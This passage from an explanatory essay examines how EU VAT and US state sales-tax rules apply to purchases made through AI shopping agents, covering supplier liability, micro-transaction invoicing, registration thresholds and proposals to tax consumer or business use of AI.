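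Briselius applies these conditions to shopping agents from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. In the versions he studied, the shop set the price, received the money and shipped the goods, but the customer confirmed the order and the payment inside the AI company's app. Under European Commission guidance, providing a shopping cart counts as involvement in ordering, and connecting the customer to a payment company counts as involvement in charging them.

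The guidance isn't binding. An AI company could argue that it only displays the order and that the shop takes it. Briselius finds the Commission's reading stronger but considers the question open. Aleksandra Bal, a tax specialist at Stripe who wrote the Bloomberg Government article, is more confident that an operator with a checkout in its own app would have to collect.

Under a separate rule for digital services, such as the price history in the printer errand, the operator is the supplier if it authorizes the charge, authorizes delivery or sets the general terms. In one EU court case, the platform Fenix International took customers' payments, kept 20% and set the terms on which creators sold their content. The court treated such powers as more important than whether the customer knew the creator's identity.

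The court applied the same reasoning to app stores in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *EU Court Clarifies VAT Rules for App Stores in Landmark Case* describes a dispute over who supplied the extras players bought in games by Xyrality, a German developer. The court held that an app store can be the supplier even if the order confirmation names the developer, according to Baker McKenzie's *CJEU judgment in XYRALITY (C-101/24)*. An agent's operator therefore can't avoid the tax just by putting the data seller's name on the receipt.

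Taking a commission may not by itself make a platform the supplier. In July 2025 a German court ruled that a marketplace for NFTs, which are digital collectibles, didn't have to account for VAT on its users' sales. The marketplace took a commission, but the sellers chose the price, the length of the sale and the buyer.

The rule for digital services could solve part of the problem with x402's sellers. If customers load money into an account with an AI company and its agents spend that money on data, the company probably authorizes each charge. It would then owe the VAT on sales to consumers, and the tax authority could deal with one large company instead of thousands of tiny sellers. But when a developer runs an agent and wallet at home, there is no such company to authorize the charges.

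To decide who must collect sales tax, US states mostly look at who handles the payment, but they disagree about what counts as handling it. Illinois says software companies with payment features probably have to collect even if they don't directly process payments (Bloomberg Tax, *Illinois DOR Clarifies Marketplace Facilitator Rules for Software Providers*, 2025). Indiana decided that a company that only hosted auction software did not have to (Bloomberg Tax, *Indiana DOR Rules Auction Software Provider Is Not a Marketplace Facilitator*, 2026). Colorado reached a similar decision about a company that processed payments and checked for fraud but had no control over prices or delivery (Bloomberg Tax, *Colorado DOR Rules Taxpayer not Liable for Sales Tax*, 2026). An agent that arranges a purchase and connects the customer to a payment company might have to collect in Illinois but not in Indiana.

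Many digital purchases may fall outside these rules. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Regulation 1684.5. Marketplace Sales* (2026) refers to sellers' "tangible personal property", which means physical goods. According to KPMG's *State and Local Tax Technology Checklist* (2025), Illinois doesn't tax cloud software that the customer never downloads, unless the customer receives an API (a way for programs to connect to the service) or a desktop agent. A company whose agent connects through an API could therefore owe tax when a person using the same service in a browser would not.

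### Invoices for sales of a tenth of a cent

Suppose a data company in the EU sells a customer 30,000 lookups in a month at a tenth of a cent each. The customer owes €30 plus €6 in VAT. The VAT on a single lookup is a fiftieth of a cent, so if the seller rounded the tax on each lookup to the nearest cent, the total VAT would be zero.

EU law lets the seller put a calendar month's sales to one customer on a single invoice, and the €6 then needs no rounding. Sellers have no general right to the more favorable rounding method. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that countries didn't have to let sellers round VAT down on each item, as the supermarket group Ahold wanted to do.

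Registration thresholds matter more, because they determine whether a small seller has to charge tax. Many US states have required sellers to register once they have either $100,000 in annual sales or 200 transactions in the state. At 2 cents a sale, a data seller would reach 200 transactions after earning $4, but it would need 5 million sales to earn $100,000. Illinois dropped its 200-transaction test in January 2026, according to the Multistate Tax Commission's *Nexus Director's Update* (2026). A state that wants to tax agents' purchases without requiring sellers with only a few dollars in sales to register would be wise to drop the test too.

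The EU is stricter with foreign sellers. A company outside the EU has to charge VAT on its first sale of a digital service to an EU consumer. Such a company with the median revenue of sellers on Base, $2.50 in August, would in theory have to register over a few cents of tax, but no tax authority is likely to look for the company.

New reporting rules could make tiny sales expensive to administer again. Calviño (2025) writes in *The EU approves new VAT rules for e-commerce* that from 2030, companies selling to other EU countries will have to report each transaction digitally in real time. The data company would have to send 30,000 reports about €30 of sales if every lookup counted as a transaction, but only one if it could report each monthly invoice instead.

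Regulators still have to settle some invoicing details. EY (2026) reports that the European Commission's VAT advisers want an explanation of how companies should issue electronic invoices for continuous supplies. The Commission's *VAT in the Digital Age* (2026) announces a work program for implementing the reform. For agents' purchases, being able to combine sales on one invoice may matter more than the tax rate.

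### Should only final consumers pay?

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) want taxes on AI services to work like VAT, with relief for businesses. A token tax would apply to a consumer's chatbot but not to AI in a factory or laboratory. According to a New York Times quotation on TaxProf Blog, Lockwood would tax the use of ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to create an advertising campaign.

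Their reason is that a tax on business inputs can make companies choose a less efficient way to produce, as a robot tax can. They also expect consumption taxes to become more important if AI reduces wages. In their model, a permanent consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, for example, someone with €100 can buy goods worth €80 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20% of the money at the start. The tax therefore still raises revenue from people who live off their wealth when there is little wage income left.

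But relief for business use would remove most of the tax base of many proposals to tax agents. If the small firm in the printer errand were in a country with 20% VAT, its suppliers would charge about $60 in tax on the printer and data, and the firm would normally reclaim all of it. In the chain of five agents, only the final sale would raise lasting revenue, and only if the client was a consumer. There is no reliable figure for how much agents buy for businesses, but most paid trade between machines is probably in business inputs such as data, software and computing.

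When businesses reclaim the VAT they pay on AI, a general VAT recovers that revenue from their later sales to consumers. If a shoe company uses AI to create an advertisement, it reclaims the VAT on the AI, but its customers pay VAT on the shoes. A special tax on consumers' AI use would not apply to the shoes, so it would raise money from people who chat with AI but almost nothing from companies that use it to replace staff.

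VAT falls on business use in some industries. Banks, insurers and hospitals in the EU generally don't charge VAT on their main services, so they can't reclaim the VAT on what they buy for them. An insurer that spends €20,000 on AI agents may pay another €4,000 in VAT, but it pays no VAT on a clerk's wages. It can avoid most of that cost by running its own model, though it would still pay VAT on the computers and electricity.

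### The case for taxing business use

Some supporters of AI taxes want the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood propose. Steyer's proposed charge, for example, would exempt consumers. That makes sense if the purpose is to slow the replacement of workers or make the companies that benefit from it pay.

Faivre and Cen also cite an economic argument for this from Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that companies ignore one of the costs of layoffs. If an insurer replaces 20 clerks with AI, the clerks spend less at local shops and restaurants, but the insurer's accounts show only the savings on wages. A tax on automation could make the insurer take those losses into account. The argument is weaker if the clerks quickly find other jobs, or if the insurer cuts its prices and its customers spend the savings elsewhere.

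Korinek has made a related argument with Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on technology that replaces workers could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. As with a robot tax, this benefit can justify some inefficiency when redistribution is costly. The two positions are compatible because one concerns raising revenue and the other concerns changing which technology companies develop. Once human labor has lost most of its value, the tax can no longer do much to protect wages.

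Governments with a VAT could tax business use of AI by no longer letting companies reclaim the VAT they pay on AI services. AI companies would keep charging VAT as they do now. At a 20% rate, a business that spent €10 million on AI would pay €2 million in VAT that it couldn't reclaim. Officials wouldn't need to count tokens, but they would have to define an AI service and split the price of software packages that include one. The tax would also cascade, since businesses would pass it on in prices that are themselves taxed. Companies could avoid much of it by running open-weight models themselves.

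Relief for business inputs could also fail if AI systems eventually produced mainly for one another, because VAT depends on a final buyer who can't reclaim it. Korinek and Lockwood consider a hypothetical economy in which autonomous AI systems own the capital and use much of what they produce themselves. Taxes on human consumption would then miss a growing share of output, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

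### The EU's ban on a second VAT

An EU country's own tax on AI use couldn't resemble VAT too closely. Article 401 of the EU's VAT Directive allows other national taxes only if they aren't turnover taxes. The EU's highest court looks for four features of VAT: the tax applies generally to goods and services, it is proportional to the price, sellers charge it at every stage of production, and they can deduct the tax from earlier stages.

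In 2020 the court allowed Hungary to keep a special tax on telephone companies' revenue, because companies didn't charge it at every stage of production and distribution and couldn't deduct tax paid earlier. A token tax on sales to consumers would probably be legal too, since it would cover one kind of service at one stage. A percentage tax on everything agents bought, with credits for tax already paid, would be much closer to a second VAT. Removing the credits would make it look less like VAT, but businesses would then pay tax on top of earlier tax.
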